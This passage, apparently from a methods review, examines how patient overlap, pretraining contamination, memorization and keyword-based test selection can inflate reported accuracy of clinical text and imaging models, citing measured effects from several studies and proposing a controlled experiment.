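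The 18 notes were probably just harder than average. Three of the nine models were not trained on the Manitoba notes, so overlap could not have helped them, and their F1-scores rose by 0.92, 1.49 and 1.64 points. Their average rise was 1.35 points, compared with 1.18 for the six trained models. This comparison suggests that overlap raised the trained models' scores by about 0.2 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

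With so few shared patients, the study could hardly have detected inflation even if the models did much better on them. If accuracy were 20 points higher on shared patients, overall accuracy would rise by 0.083 × 20, or about 1.7 points. Analyzing the 18 notes alone doesn't help much, because at 80% accuracy the standard error is 9.4 points. Remembering a patient's old label would also have helped little. Four of the 18 patients had a test note describing harm from a medicine, and only two of those four had such a note in training.

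Katz and colleagues add that removing the notes raised every model's F1-score with some training seeds and lowered it with others. They argue that memorization would have made the score fall every time. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but chance could hide an effect of a few points. The results support the published scores, because 8.3% overlap can't inflate them much. They don't show how much a model gains from having seen a patient in training, so we can't use them to predict what happens in an archive where most test patients are also in the training set.

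*Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling* compared random and patient-level splits. Its models predicted scores from the topics of therapy sessions. With patients' topics, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.12 on random splits and 0.05 on patient-level splits. With therapists' topics, it was 0.20 and 0.16. Leakage would produce differences in this direction, but the confidence intervals overlap, and correlations this weak make any effect of leakage hard to measure. The team chose to interpret the random-split models because they "showed superior performance", which is a poor reason if leakage raised their scores.

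Other work on clinical text has found overlap without measuring its effect on scores. *Prompting is not enough* traced three ways that labels could leak between recordings of the same patient, but gives no figure for any of them because the leaks interacted and the affected programs didn't produce predictions that the team could compare. In controlled experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that copied notes distort what is learned by topic models and by programs that look for words occurring together, but they didn't measure whether copying inflates test scores.

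### Similar sentences in biomedical text

The best-known measurements of shared text come from biomedical research papers and patents. Elangovan and colleagues compared each test text with every training text and kept the similarity of the closest match. For each pair, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of word counts, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Averaging the best matches over the whole test set gives one figure for its overlap with the training set.

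They then varied the overlap in AIMed, a collection used to train models to find pairs of proteins that interact. A sentence that names several proteins can produce several examples, which differ only in the pair of proteins marked. A random split can therefore put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Keeping everything from one source document together, instead of splitting at random, lowered the average similarity from 97% to 67% for single words and from 73% to 21% for three-word sequences. F1-scores fell by about 13 or 14 points for all three models.

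| Model | Random split | Documents kept together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT (pretrained on biomedical papers) | 77.9 | 64.4 | 13.5 |
| BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 | 13.8 |

Each model was tested by ten-fold cross-validation, which puts every example in the test set once, so the drop can't be due to a harder selection of test examples. But two examples made from one sentence are much more alike than most pairs of reports on one patient. The nearest equivalent in a report archive is an amended report that differs from the original by one word.

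For four other collections, the team kept the usual split and grouped the test texts by their similarity to the closest training text. They scored a fine-tuned BERT, a general language model, on each group.

| Best-match similarity | Gene names, F1 | Chemicals in patents, F1 | Protein interaction papers, F1 | Same papers, accuracy | Film reviews, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 74.5 | – | 56.4 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
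| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 92.7 |
| 0.75 and above | 78.5 | 96.7 | – | – | 96.8 |

Scores mostly rise with similarity to the training texts, but there are several exceptions. For gene names, the model did worse on the most similar group of test texts than on the next most similar, although 41 of the 47 texts in the top group had a perfect match in the training set. The team traced the drop in recall to six texts that were also in the training set word for word, so the model hadn't learned even those correctly. With only 47 texts in the group, a few mistakes change the score a lot.

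For the protein interaction papers, accuracy fell while the F1-score rose. Half of the training papers described an interaction, compared with 17% of the test papers, and papers that described one were slightly more similar to the training set. The groups may therefore have had different proportions of these papers, which affects the two measures differently. For film reviews, the trend nearly disappeared when the team divided the test set into four equal groups (92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%).

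Comparing these groups has the same weakness as comparing seen and new purchases, because the groups contain different texts. A sentence that closely resembles many others in chemical patents may be easy because it is formulaic. The AIMed experiment is stronger evidence that overlap itself raises scores, since the same examples were tested under both splits.

### Slices from the same brain scan

The largest measured effects of shared patients come from medical images. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three image networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. An MRI scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. The team compared splitting the slices at random, which could put slices of one brain in both the training and test sets, with keeping each person's slices in the same set. The table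 gives the average test accuracy of the three networks.

| Data | People | Each person on one side | Slices split at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 points |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 points |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 points |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 points |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 43.7 points |

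The paper's summary gives the inflation as 29% to 55%. These are percentage points, and the highest figures match the worst-affected networks.

The experiment with random labels showed that the extra accuracy came from recognizing brains in the training set and repeating their labels. The team labeled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, so nothing in a brain could reveal the label. The networks still got about 95% of slices right when the team split the slices at random. When all of each person's slices were on the same side of the split, accuracy was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

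Accuracy was inflated more when the dataset was small. When Yagis and colleagues drew 34 people from OASIS instead of 200, average accuracy on new people fell to 55%, while accuracy with slices split at random rose to 99%. They acknowledge that their networks overfitted, often reaching 100% on the training data but never much above 70% on new people. A better-trained network might be more accurate on new people, which would narrow the gap.

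*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* describes a similar result with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from short segments scored 99.8% when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

### Brain tumors

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found a much smaller effect. They trained four networks to distinguish three types of tumor, using the public collection of scans from 233 brain tumor patients. They compared a patient-level split with an image-level split that had the same number of slices of each tumor type in every part. Balanced accuracy, which gives each tumor type equal weight, was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher on the image-level split.

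| Network | Patients kept together | Patients on both sides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 points |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 points |

The contrast with Yagis is partly because these networks already did well on new patients, so they had at most 8 points to gain. The relative drop in errors was still large. ResNet50's balanced error rate was 6.1% on new patients and 1.8% on the image-level split, so a developer relying on that split would expect less than a third of the errors that the network makes on new patients. The image-level split also made the network's confidence look much more reliable than it was. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3 points on that split, compared with 3.2 on new patients.

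The differences persisted when Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for two networks with new random seeds. They found no exact duplicates among the slices, so removing duplicates would have changed nothing. However, the networks trained on different slices under the two splits, and slices from one patient also share a scanner and a tumor location.

A second experiment kept the test slices fixed and compared two versions of each network. One version was trained with extra slices from the test patients, and the other with the same number of slices, of the same tumor types, from other patients. When every eligible test patient had slices in training, the first version's balanced accuracy was higher by 5.9 and 0.2 points on the two test sets for ResNet50, and by 4.5 and 1.9 points for DenseNet121. Only the 5.9-point difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests,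 and the effect didn't grow steadily as more test patients were added to training. The experiment suggests that training on slices from the test patients raises accuracy, but it was too small to determine by how much.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* examined several brain tumor collections, including one in which 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical image in training. Removing those test images raised average balanced accuracy across nine networks by 0.9 points, and the best network stayed at 95.0%. At first glance, this seems to be evidence against any inflation.

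The paper warns against concluding that the test was sound. Many of the remaining test images may still have come from patients in the training set. The removed images may also have been harder than the rest, which would hide any advantage from having seen them. To check whether they were harder, the team tested two models that had not trained on the collection, one biomedical and one general-purpose, much as the Manitoba study used untrained models. The biomedical model scored 3.5 points higher on the removed images than on the others, and the general-purpose model scored 10.1 points lower, so the check was inconclusive.

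The networks may instead have used an easier shortcut than memorizing images. The collection's images with and without tumors came from different sources, and a program given only file properties, such as each image's size and dimensions, separated the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy.

### The other eye

Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, tested whether a model does better on one eye after training on the same patient's other eye. They used photographs of both eyes from 3,332 patients, 500 of whom were in the test set. For 362 of these 500, they moved the left eye into the training set and tested on the right eye. The other 138 had neither eye in training. They removed an equal number of other eyes to keep the training set's size at 4,664. They compared this model with one trained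 on none of the test patients, using the same test eyes, and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

On the 362 exposed eyes, the model trained on the patients' other eyes had an average AUROC 1.23 points higher (on a scale of 100). On the eyes of the 138 unseen patients, its average was 0.41 points lower. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes any general difference between the models and leaves an advantage of 1.64 points. The advantage was positive with all three seeds but ranged from 0.67 to 2.87 points, and with the only seed tested for significance, the difference on exposed eyes could have been due to chance.

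Images of a patient's two eyes come from the same camera and show similar patterns of blood vessels, and the eyes share much of the same medical history, but their diagnoses can differ. In 52.8% of the cases where a patient had a particular disease, it was recorded in only one eye. A model that had memorized the label for one eye would therefore often be wrong about the other, which may be why patient overlap had such a small effect.

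Shared patients can inflate accuracy even when a model has little capacity to memorize. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, compared the two kinds of split on images of blood cells from people with and without leukemia. The image network was frozen, so training changed only a simple classifier that used its output. AUROC was about 0.04 higher when cells from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

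### From images to reports

Shared patients probably inflate accuracy less for report models than in the slice experiments. Neighboring slices come from the same scan and show almost the same anatomy, whereas two reports on one patient may be written months apart, by different radiologists, about different parts of the body.

The labels also differ in how much they change over time. A person with Alzheimer's disease has it in every slice, and each patient in Li and Oluwadare's collection had only one type of tumor, so a network that can identify the patient can always give the correct label. This doesn't work reliably for a report classifier that detects pneumonia, because most patients with pneumonia in March won't have it in September. Labels such as "history of cancer" change much less, so shared patients could raise accuracy more there. The fellow-eye study is a closer match for reports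 whose labels often change, though photographs of a patient's two eyes taken at the same time are still more alike than most reports written months apart.

Radiologists can paste whole paragraphs from a patient's old report into a new one, a kind of overlap that images lack. Templates can also make different patients' reports identical, whereas Li and Oluwadare found little sign of near-identical image slices from different patients. The image studies therefore can't set an upper limit on how much overlap inflates accuracy for reports, and they don't test the effect of templates. The emrQA experiments do test templates, but in the wording of questions rather than reports.

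There is reason to expect some inflation when a report-level split has much more patient overlap between training and test sets than the hospital will see in use. The evidence doesn't justify assuming a particular amount, whether the 30 points from Yagis or the zero from Katz.

### An experiment on one archive

A hospital could measure this inflation with one archive and one test set, by training models on sets that differ only in whether they include the test patients or the test templates. No published study seems to have done this with clinical reports, although the fixed-test experiments on brain slices and eyes come close.

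1. Choose 2,000 patients with at least two reports. Put each patient's latest report in the test set and fix that set for the whole experiment.
2. Build a common training set from other patients' reports, leaving out any that use the same templates as the test reports.
3. Add a block of reports for the patient comparison. This is either the test patients' earlier reports or an equal number from other patients, matched by label, examination type and year.
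4. Add a second block for the template comparison. This contains other patients' reports that either use the test reports' templates or have the same labels in different wording.
5. Train a model on each of the four combinations with, say, five seeds, and score all of them on the same 2,000 reports.

The earlier reports in step 3 should not use the test templates, or the effect of shared patients will be mixed with the effect of shared templates. Text repeated only within one patient's reports can stay, because copying text from earlier reports into later ones is part of how shared patients inflate accuracy.

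All four training sets are the same size, and every model is tested on the same reports. Differences in test difficulty therefore can't cause a gap in accuracy between the models, as they can when developers remove overlapping reports from a test set. Comparing the four combinations also shows whether shared patients and shared templates together inflate accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

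Two thousand reports should be enough to detect a modest effect of shared patients. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the reports, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10 / 2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The template comparison would be less precise, because many test reports may use the same few templates, and a model will tend to get reports with the same template all right or all wrong. The whole experiment needs 20 training runs, while Li and Oluwadare used 72 for their fixed-test experiment.

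The starting model must not have been pretrained on the archive, since all four versions would then have seen the test patients. Developers should score patients whose label has changed since their last report separately from those whose label has stayed the same. Remembering old labels should raise a model's accuracy on patients whose label is unchanged and lower it on the rest. Developers could also give each patient a random label, as Yagis and colleagues did, and retrain. If a model trained on the patients' earlier reports then scores well above 50% on their latest ones, it can recognize patients from the text.

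Step 3 adds only earlier reports, so the result applies to a hospital that trains on its archive and then sees the same patients again. A report-level split can also put a patient's later reports in the training set. Developers could measure that effect by testing on a report from the middle of each patient's record and adding those later reports to the training set.

The inflation formula could then combine the measured gap with the shares of returning patients in the test set and in the clinic. If accuracy is 2 points higher on familiar patients and the shares are 90% and 30%, a report-level split inflates accuracy by 1.2 points, which many hospitals could accept. If the gap is 15 points, the inflation is 9 points. The gap may differ between a model that detects pneumonia and one that detects a history of cancer, so the experiment would need to cover both labels that change often and labels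 that rarely do.

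## What the model had seen before the test set was drawn

Excluding the fine-tuning reports from the test set doesn't prevent leakage if the model trained on the test reports at an earlier stage. Suppose a hospital pretrains a model on all two million of its reports and then fine-tunes it on 5,000 labeled ones. The hospital draws 500 test reports from the same archive, excluding the 5,000 by identifier. This rules out only 0.25% of the reports the model trained on, and all 500 test reports were in the pretraining data.

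In *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) define training to include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the model, as well as worked examples in a prompt, which do not. Test reports can also affect a score in several other ways.

| Stage | How a test report gets in | What comes with it |
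|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developers use the whole archive or a public collection such as MIMIC | The full text, including any diagnosis in it |
| Fine-tuning | The training set has a copy under another identifier | The label |
| Model selection | Developers keep the version that scores best on the test reports | Information about the labels, through the scores |
| Prompt writing | Developers reword instructions after seeing errors on test reports | Information about the labels, through the new wording |
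| Examples in prompts | Developers take labeled examples from the test set | The label |
| Retrieval database | A search program adds similar archive reports to the prompt | The text, and any label stored with it |
| Automatic labeling | A tool that learned from the test reports labels the training reports | Information about the labels, through the tool |

### How test reports get in

Pretraining is the hardest stage to check, because many developers do not publish their training data. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b with notes from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston hospital's records, and acknowledges that either model may already have been trained on them. Researchers need approval to download MIMIC, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *EarlyDx* that text derived from it circulates widely. A hospital's private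 archive is less likely to be in a commercial model's training data. The bigger risk is that the hospital pretrained the model on its own reports, or is using a specialist model built from them. For example, a Veterans Affairs hospital could not assume that RadBERT had not been trained on its old reports.

Developers can also fit a model to the test set without training on it. If they try twenty prompts on the test reports and keep the best, its score will be too high, as a validation score is, because they chose the prompt by its results on those same reports. Miao and colleagues recommend a separate set of reports for choosing prompts, and mention earlier studies that used 5% of the data or at least 50 to 100 examples.

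When a model searches a database of reports, the closest match to a test report may be the test report itself, and the model can copy its diagnosis. The patient's earlier reports may be legitimate to retrieve, but the later ones would not exist yet in actual use. The database therefore needs a separate cutoff date for each test report. Li and colleagues apply this kind of limit in their benchmark of 154,834 emergency visits by taking a patient's history only from earlier admissions.

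Labeling tools can leak test answers indirectly. Suppose radiologists label 3,000 reports, and developers use them to train a small program that labels 200,000 more reports for training a large model. If the developers then test the large model on some of the original 3,000, its training labels came from a program trained on the test answers. If they also use the program to label the test set, the large model's answers are marked correct when they reproduce the program's mistakes.

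Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, trained models to judge whether the differences between two chest X-ray reports matter clinically, and tested them on ReEvalMed, a set of 400 report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. To create training data, they had a language model study the ReEvalMed pairs, write a general description of each kind of error, and use the descriptions to insert errors into 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. The team prohibited the language model from copying or paraphrasing the test pairs, but that would not keep other reports on the same patients out of the training data. The descriptions also carried some information about the test set into training.

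### Text without its label

Some researchers argue that training on a test report's text is harmless as long as the label is not included. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes a way to check this by pretraining a small model from scratch three times: on ordinary text, on that text plus the test texts, and on that text plus the test texts with their prompts and answers. In a similar comparison with eight open models and general text, *CoreEval* (2025) found that training on the test texts alone did not raise scores overall, but including the answers raised them substantially. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024), which also used general text, found that pretraining on unlabeled test text did not measurably inflate scores.

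Lu and colleagues similarly argue that a model that had seen the original MIMIC reports would not have learned which changes matter, because the errors in their test pairs were added later. This is convincing for their task, since the prompt includes the original report and memorizing it gives the model nothing extra. The argument would not hold for a test that shows only the altered report and asks for the error. A model that had memorized "left pleural effusion" could then pick out "right pleural effusion" without any medical reasoning.

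The team also tested models on 50 pairs from Open-i, another chest X-ray collection. Several models got every pair right, probably because the reports are short and simple, so the test could hardly reveal a difference between familiar and unfamiliar reports. Open-i is public, so the models may have trained on it too.

### Text that contains its answer

The distinction between text and label is less clear in clinical records, because the text often contains the answer. If the task is to write an impression from the findings, a model pretrained on whole reports has already trained on both. The model in the privacy study by Ronaghi and colleagues likewise learned patients' diagnoses from the notes, without separate labels.

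A model that looks for fractures in reports probably gains less from unlabeled text, because it receives the whole report during the test and still has to learn what counts as a fracture.

Repetition makes memorization more likely. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models on text that included different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and results on two modified versions of the test indicated that the gain came from memorization. Adding fresh text weakened the effect. In a report archive, text copied from earlier reports into later ones could increase memorization.

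Pretraining on an archive can also help legitimately, because the model learns the hospital's vocabulary and abbreviations. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) separated this benefit from knowledge of the test examples. Pretraining on related text raised scores, but pretraining on some kinds of altered test examples raised them further. A hospital could make the same comparison by pretraining one model with the test reports and another with an equal number of other reports from its archive.

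### Shared cases in pathology benchmarks

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, measured how much training sets and benchmarks overlap for models that answer questions about pathology slides. These models work from images as well as text. Many of their training sets and benchmarks use slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumor data. Each slide's barcode identifies the contributing institution, the patient and the slide, so the team could calculate

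case overlap = (benchmark patients also in the training set) / (all benchmark patients)

and the same ratio for institutions. They compared eight training sets with four benchmarks. One training set, from WSI-Bench, included between 83.1% and 100% of the patients in each benchmark. The 83.1% was for WSI-Bench's own test set. Another collection, WSI-VQA, had no patients in both its training and test sets, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training patients.

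Shared institutions matter because slides carry traces of a laboratory's stains and scanner. A simple classifier using the numerical output of two image models identified the institution with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980, respectively. It also identified the patient for 14.0% and 20.3% of slides, 45 and 65 times the rate expected from guessing. A hospital's templates and house style could similarly identify its reports.

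To see whether the overlap raised scores, the team tested a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on a benchmark that included some patients who were in its training data and some who were not. The last column below gives the standard error of each gap, calculated from the published percentages and counts, assuming that answers are independent.

| Group | Patients in training | New patients | Gap | Standard error |
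|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% (n = 78) | 64.3% (n = 14) | 7.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% (n = 190) | 61.1% (n = 36) | 6.3 points | 8.8 points |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% (n = 325) | 62.1% (n = 58) | 3.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% (n = 233) | 61.4% (n = 44) | 3.4 points | 8.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the model did better on familiar patients in all four groups. But every gap is smaller than its standard error, and the groups are not independent, because the uterine cancer cases are in both the second and third rows. The results are compatible with scores being inflated by several points or not at all.

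Published scores do not show whether patient overlap raises a model's score either. On this benchmark, the top model scored 89.6%, and its training data included 92.3% of the benchmark's patients. However, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% shared.

The audit covers only the models' training on instructions and answers. The image models inside them had already been pretrained on other collections, many of them undisclosed. Even if the audit finds no overlapping cases, a test patient's images may therefore have been in the pretraining data.

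### Two models with different splits

Comparing two models is harder still, because one may have trained on the other's test patients. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, found this problem in two of their own earlier projects on outlining gliomas, a type of brain tumor, in MRI scans. The projects had independently split the same 368 patients from the public BraTS 2020 dataset. Of the 55 test patients for one model, 45 (82%) were in the other's training set, about the share expected if the second project trained on roughly 80% of the patients.

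Their solution was to compare the models only on the 24 patients that neither had trained on. If two projects independently hold out shares h₁ and h₂ of N patients, the expected number held out from both is

N × h₁ × h₂

The first project held out 30% of its patients for validation and testing. If the second held out about 20%, the formula gives 368 × 0.30 × 0.20, or about 22 patients held out by both. Testing only on patients that every project held out is easy with two models, but more models quickly leave too few patients. If five models each held out a random 20% of the same 10,000 patients, only about three patients would be held out by all five.

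Both projects had already used the 24 patients to choose between versions of their models. One project had also started from MedSAM3, whose listed pretraining data include BraTS scans and therefore probably these patients. Kaşkaya and Şen acknowledge both problems. Retraining with a new split could fix the reuse of patients in model selection, but not the probable overlap with MedSAM3's pretraining data.

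Hospitals can use the same method to compare report models that different teams built from one archive. They need each team's list of training patients, not just its report identifiers.

### Testing for undisclosed training data

When developers do not disclose their training data, researchers can look for signs of memorization in the model's output. The simplest test gives the model the first half of a report and asks it to write the rest. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) introduced a scoring method for this called MELD, the memorization effects Levenshtein detector. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. MELD compares the model's text with the real second half:

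similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (largest possible distance)

A similarity of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match. For two passages of 400 characters, that allows up to 20 edits.

Min-K% probability does not require the model to write anything, but researchers need the probability it assigns to each token. They take the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, call that set E, and average the logarithms:

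Min-K% = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for each token xᵢ in E

With K = 20, the score for a 100-token passage depends on its 20 least likely tokens. New text usually contains some words to which the model assigns a very low probability, so a high score suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

Min-K% has worked poorly on biomedical text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), it scored 51.1 to 54.6 on articles from PubMed Central, where guessing would score about 50. On computer code, it scored 73.6 to 83.0 across five model sizes.

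In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) compared medical datasets that models might have seen with three control datasets released after the models' pretraining. The controls should have had lower Min-K% values, which are used to detect text a model has seen, but one of them, a set of clinical notes, had the highest values for every model. The team concluded that the scores mainly reflected the type of text. Another control contains existing abstracts, so the models could have seen its text despite the dataset's later release date.

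The team also had models complete passages with and without the dataset's name in the prompt. Including the name slightly improved three models' completions, but only on medical question-and-answer data. This suggests that those models may have been trained on some of the questions.

### Templates and false signs of memorization

Templates make these tests harder to interpret. A model can complete a normal chest X-ray report with "Heart size is normal" because it has seen thousands of similar reports, even if it has not seen that one. In MIMIC-CXR, 11.9% of the training reports share their findings section with another report, so even a perfect completion of one of these sections does not show which report it came from. Min-K% has a similar problem, because an unseen report that copies a common template may contain fewer unlikely words than a training report about a rare tumor.

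As with other similarity scores, changing "no effusion" to "small effusion" barely lowers a MELD score.

Studies of memorization have found a lot of this stock text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined text that medical models had reproduced, including 400 passages from clinical guidelines, and found 192 identical disclaimers. In the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, template text made up 36% of the tokens the model copied after a prompt with visit details. Of the copied passages, 45% occurred in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

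*MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match strongly suggests memorization, but the lack of one doesn't show that the data are new to the model. However, the team reviewed high scores by hand and attributed some to standard medical terminology. MELD's precision would probably be lower on heavily templated reports.

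Li and colleagues gave three models the first half of the findings section from each of 200 MIMIC radiology reports and had them write the rest. They compared each continuation with the real ending and, to try to account for stock phrasing, with a random report. GPT-5.5 matched 6.3% of ten-token sequences in the real endings, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 3.2%, and Nemotron-550B matched none. No model matched any in the random reports. The longest match was only twelve tokens and could easily be template text, so the team concluded that the test neither established memorization nor ruled out earlier exposure.

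A random report is also too weak a control. The first half of a head CT report shows what kind of report to continue, while the random report may describe a chest X-ray. A better control would be another report that covers the same type of examination and has a similar opening. Matching an unusual detail, such as a 14 mm adrenal nodule, would then be stronger evidence than matching a normal sentence.

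### When a test finds nothing

A model may have memorized a report without being able to reproduce it. Miao and colleagues therefore advise researchers who test on public datasets to list memorization as a limitation.

The prompt also affects how much a model reproduces from its training data. When Ronaghi and colleagues gave their model only demographic details, an average of 4.8% of each generated note matched long passages from the patient's real notes. When they added details of the latest visit and the first parts of its note, the share rose to 85.6%. Testing the same model with only the first prompt would have missed most of the memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues add that further training, such as turning the model into a chatbot, could make it less likely to repeat notes word for word.

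If a model completes none of 200 randomly chosen reports, the true share that it could complete might still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 95% upper limit of about 3/n, where n is the number of reports sampled. That limit does not cover reports that the model trained on but cannot complete.

Evidence that a model has seen test text does not prove that its score is inflated. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, a statistical test flagged a model that had pretrained on unlabeled test text (p = 0.015) but not one that had pretrained on other text (p = 0.33), yet the flagged model's score was not measurably inflated.

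Developers can avoid much of the uncertainty about what a model has seen by using one with public training data. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used OLMo-2 for this reason, and searched the model's training data for every sentence of its unpublished texts to check that the model had not seen them. Developers who run this search on radiology reports would need to focus on distinctive sentences, because stock phrases will appear in many other documents.

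Another option is to test only on reports written after the model's training data cutoff. Those reports cannot have been in its pretraining data, but they may contain paragraphs copied from older reports that were.

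## What keyword screening does to a test set

Keyword screening means choosing or rejecting test reports by whether they contain listed words, such as "fracture". It changes how common each finding is in the test set, and it favors cases that radiologists described in the listed words. A model's score can therefore be misleading even when the model has never seen the test reports.

### Why developers search for words

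Many findings are too rare for a random sample to include enough cases. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, used automatic tools to label the MIMIC-CXR reports. The tools found a fracture in 1.7% of examinations and a lung lesion in 2.7%, and labeled a third "No Finding". A random draw of 500 would include eight or nine fractures. If a model detects 90% of fractures, its measured detection rate on nine of them has a standard error of 10 percentage points. To collect 200 fractures at random, radiologists would have to read nearly 12,000 reports, many of them copies of normal templates, whereas a search for "fracture" would leave them far fewer to read.

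What the search does to the test depends on how developers use the keyword.

| Use of the keyword | Example | Effect on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | Search for "fracture", then have a radiologist label each report | More cases, but none that the report describes in other words |
| Exclude reports | Drop reports that contain "no acute findings" | Fewer easy normal reports |
| Set the correct answer | Label every report that contains "fracture" as positive | Credit for spotting the word |

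A keyword search for a disease often finds statements that the patient doesn't have it. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, counted twelve alert words in 6,000 reports from a Taiwanese hospital. Of 11,480 occurrences, 39% were in statements that ruled the finding out or had no bearing on an actual abnormality. For "pneumothorax" the share was 76%. Keyword screening can therefore fill a test set with normal templates, because "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" matches a search for either condition. The referring doctor's question, such as "Fall, rule out fracture", will also match unless the search skips that part of the report.

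Exclusion removes easy reports. The Essen team, for example, left plain normal templates out of its 500-report sample. Developers can also exclude reports by content without a word list. In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 3,000 reports and kept the 2,448 that had at least three abnormal findings and one normal finding.

When the keyword also determines the label, the test is circular. A program that searches for "fracture" would score 100% against labels made by searching for "fracture". Those labels would also often be wrong. In the Taiwanese test set, treating every alert word as a real or possible finding was correct for only 75% of occurrences.

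In *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes*, Mahbub, Goethert and colleagues (2024) used phrases such as "ivdu" and "track marks" to select US veterans' notes and to locate the sentences that held the answers, which an expert then checked. They also tested their model on 443 notes that had none of the phrases. They assumed that these notes did not mention injecting and counted an empty answer as correct, which gave a score of about 88%. But the team acknowledges that the list omitted fentanyl and xylazine. If one of these notes said "injects fentanyl daily", the scoring would penalize a model for finding the statement and reward it for missing it.

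### Prevalence and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of the model's positive results that are correct. It depends on prevalence, which is the share of reports that are true cases:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

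In 10,000 reports with a prevalence of 2%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity detects 180 of the 200 cases and raises 490 false alarms, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 27% (180/670). If developers enrich the test set until 40% of the 10,000 reports are cases, the same classifier detects 3,600 of 4,000 cases and raises 300 false alarms, for a PPV of 92%. A hospital that relied on the enriched test would expect one in 13 alarms to be false, but at 2% prevalence nearly three in four would be. The F1-score would rise from 41% to 91% with enrichment.

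Johnson and colleagues' data show the same effect in the other direction. A radiologist labeled 687 reports that the team had sampled to cover many diseases, and only 30 had no finding. One set of automatic rules correctly gave 26 of those 30 the "No Finding" label. Its published precision was 38%, so it also gave that label to about 42 other reports. If a third of the reports had been free of findings and the error rates had stayed the same, the precision would have been about 87%.

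### Cases that the keywords miss

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when developers enrich the test set. They often won't. A report that says "fracture" is easier to classify than one that says "cortical step-off at the distal radius", so a test set built by searching for "fracture" tends to overstate sensitivity. If keywords find 80% of true cases, and the model detects 95% of those but 60% of the rest, its true sensitivity is

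0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

A test on the keyword cases alone would give 95%.

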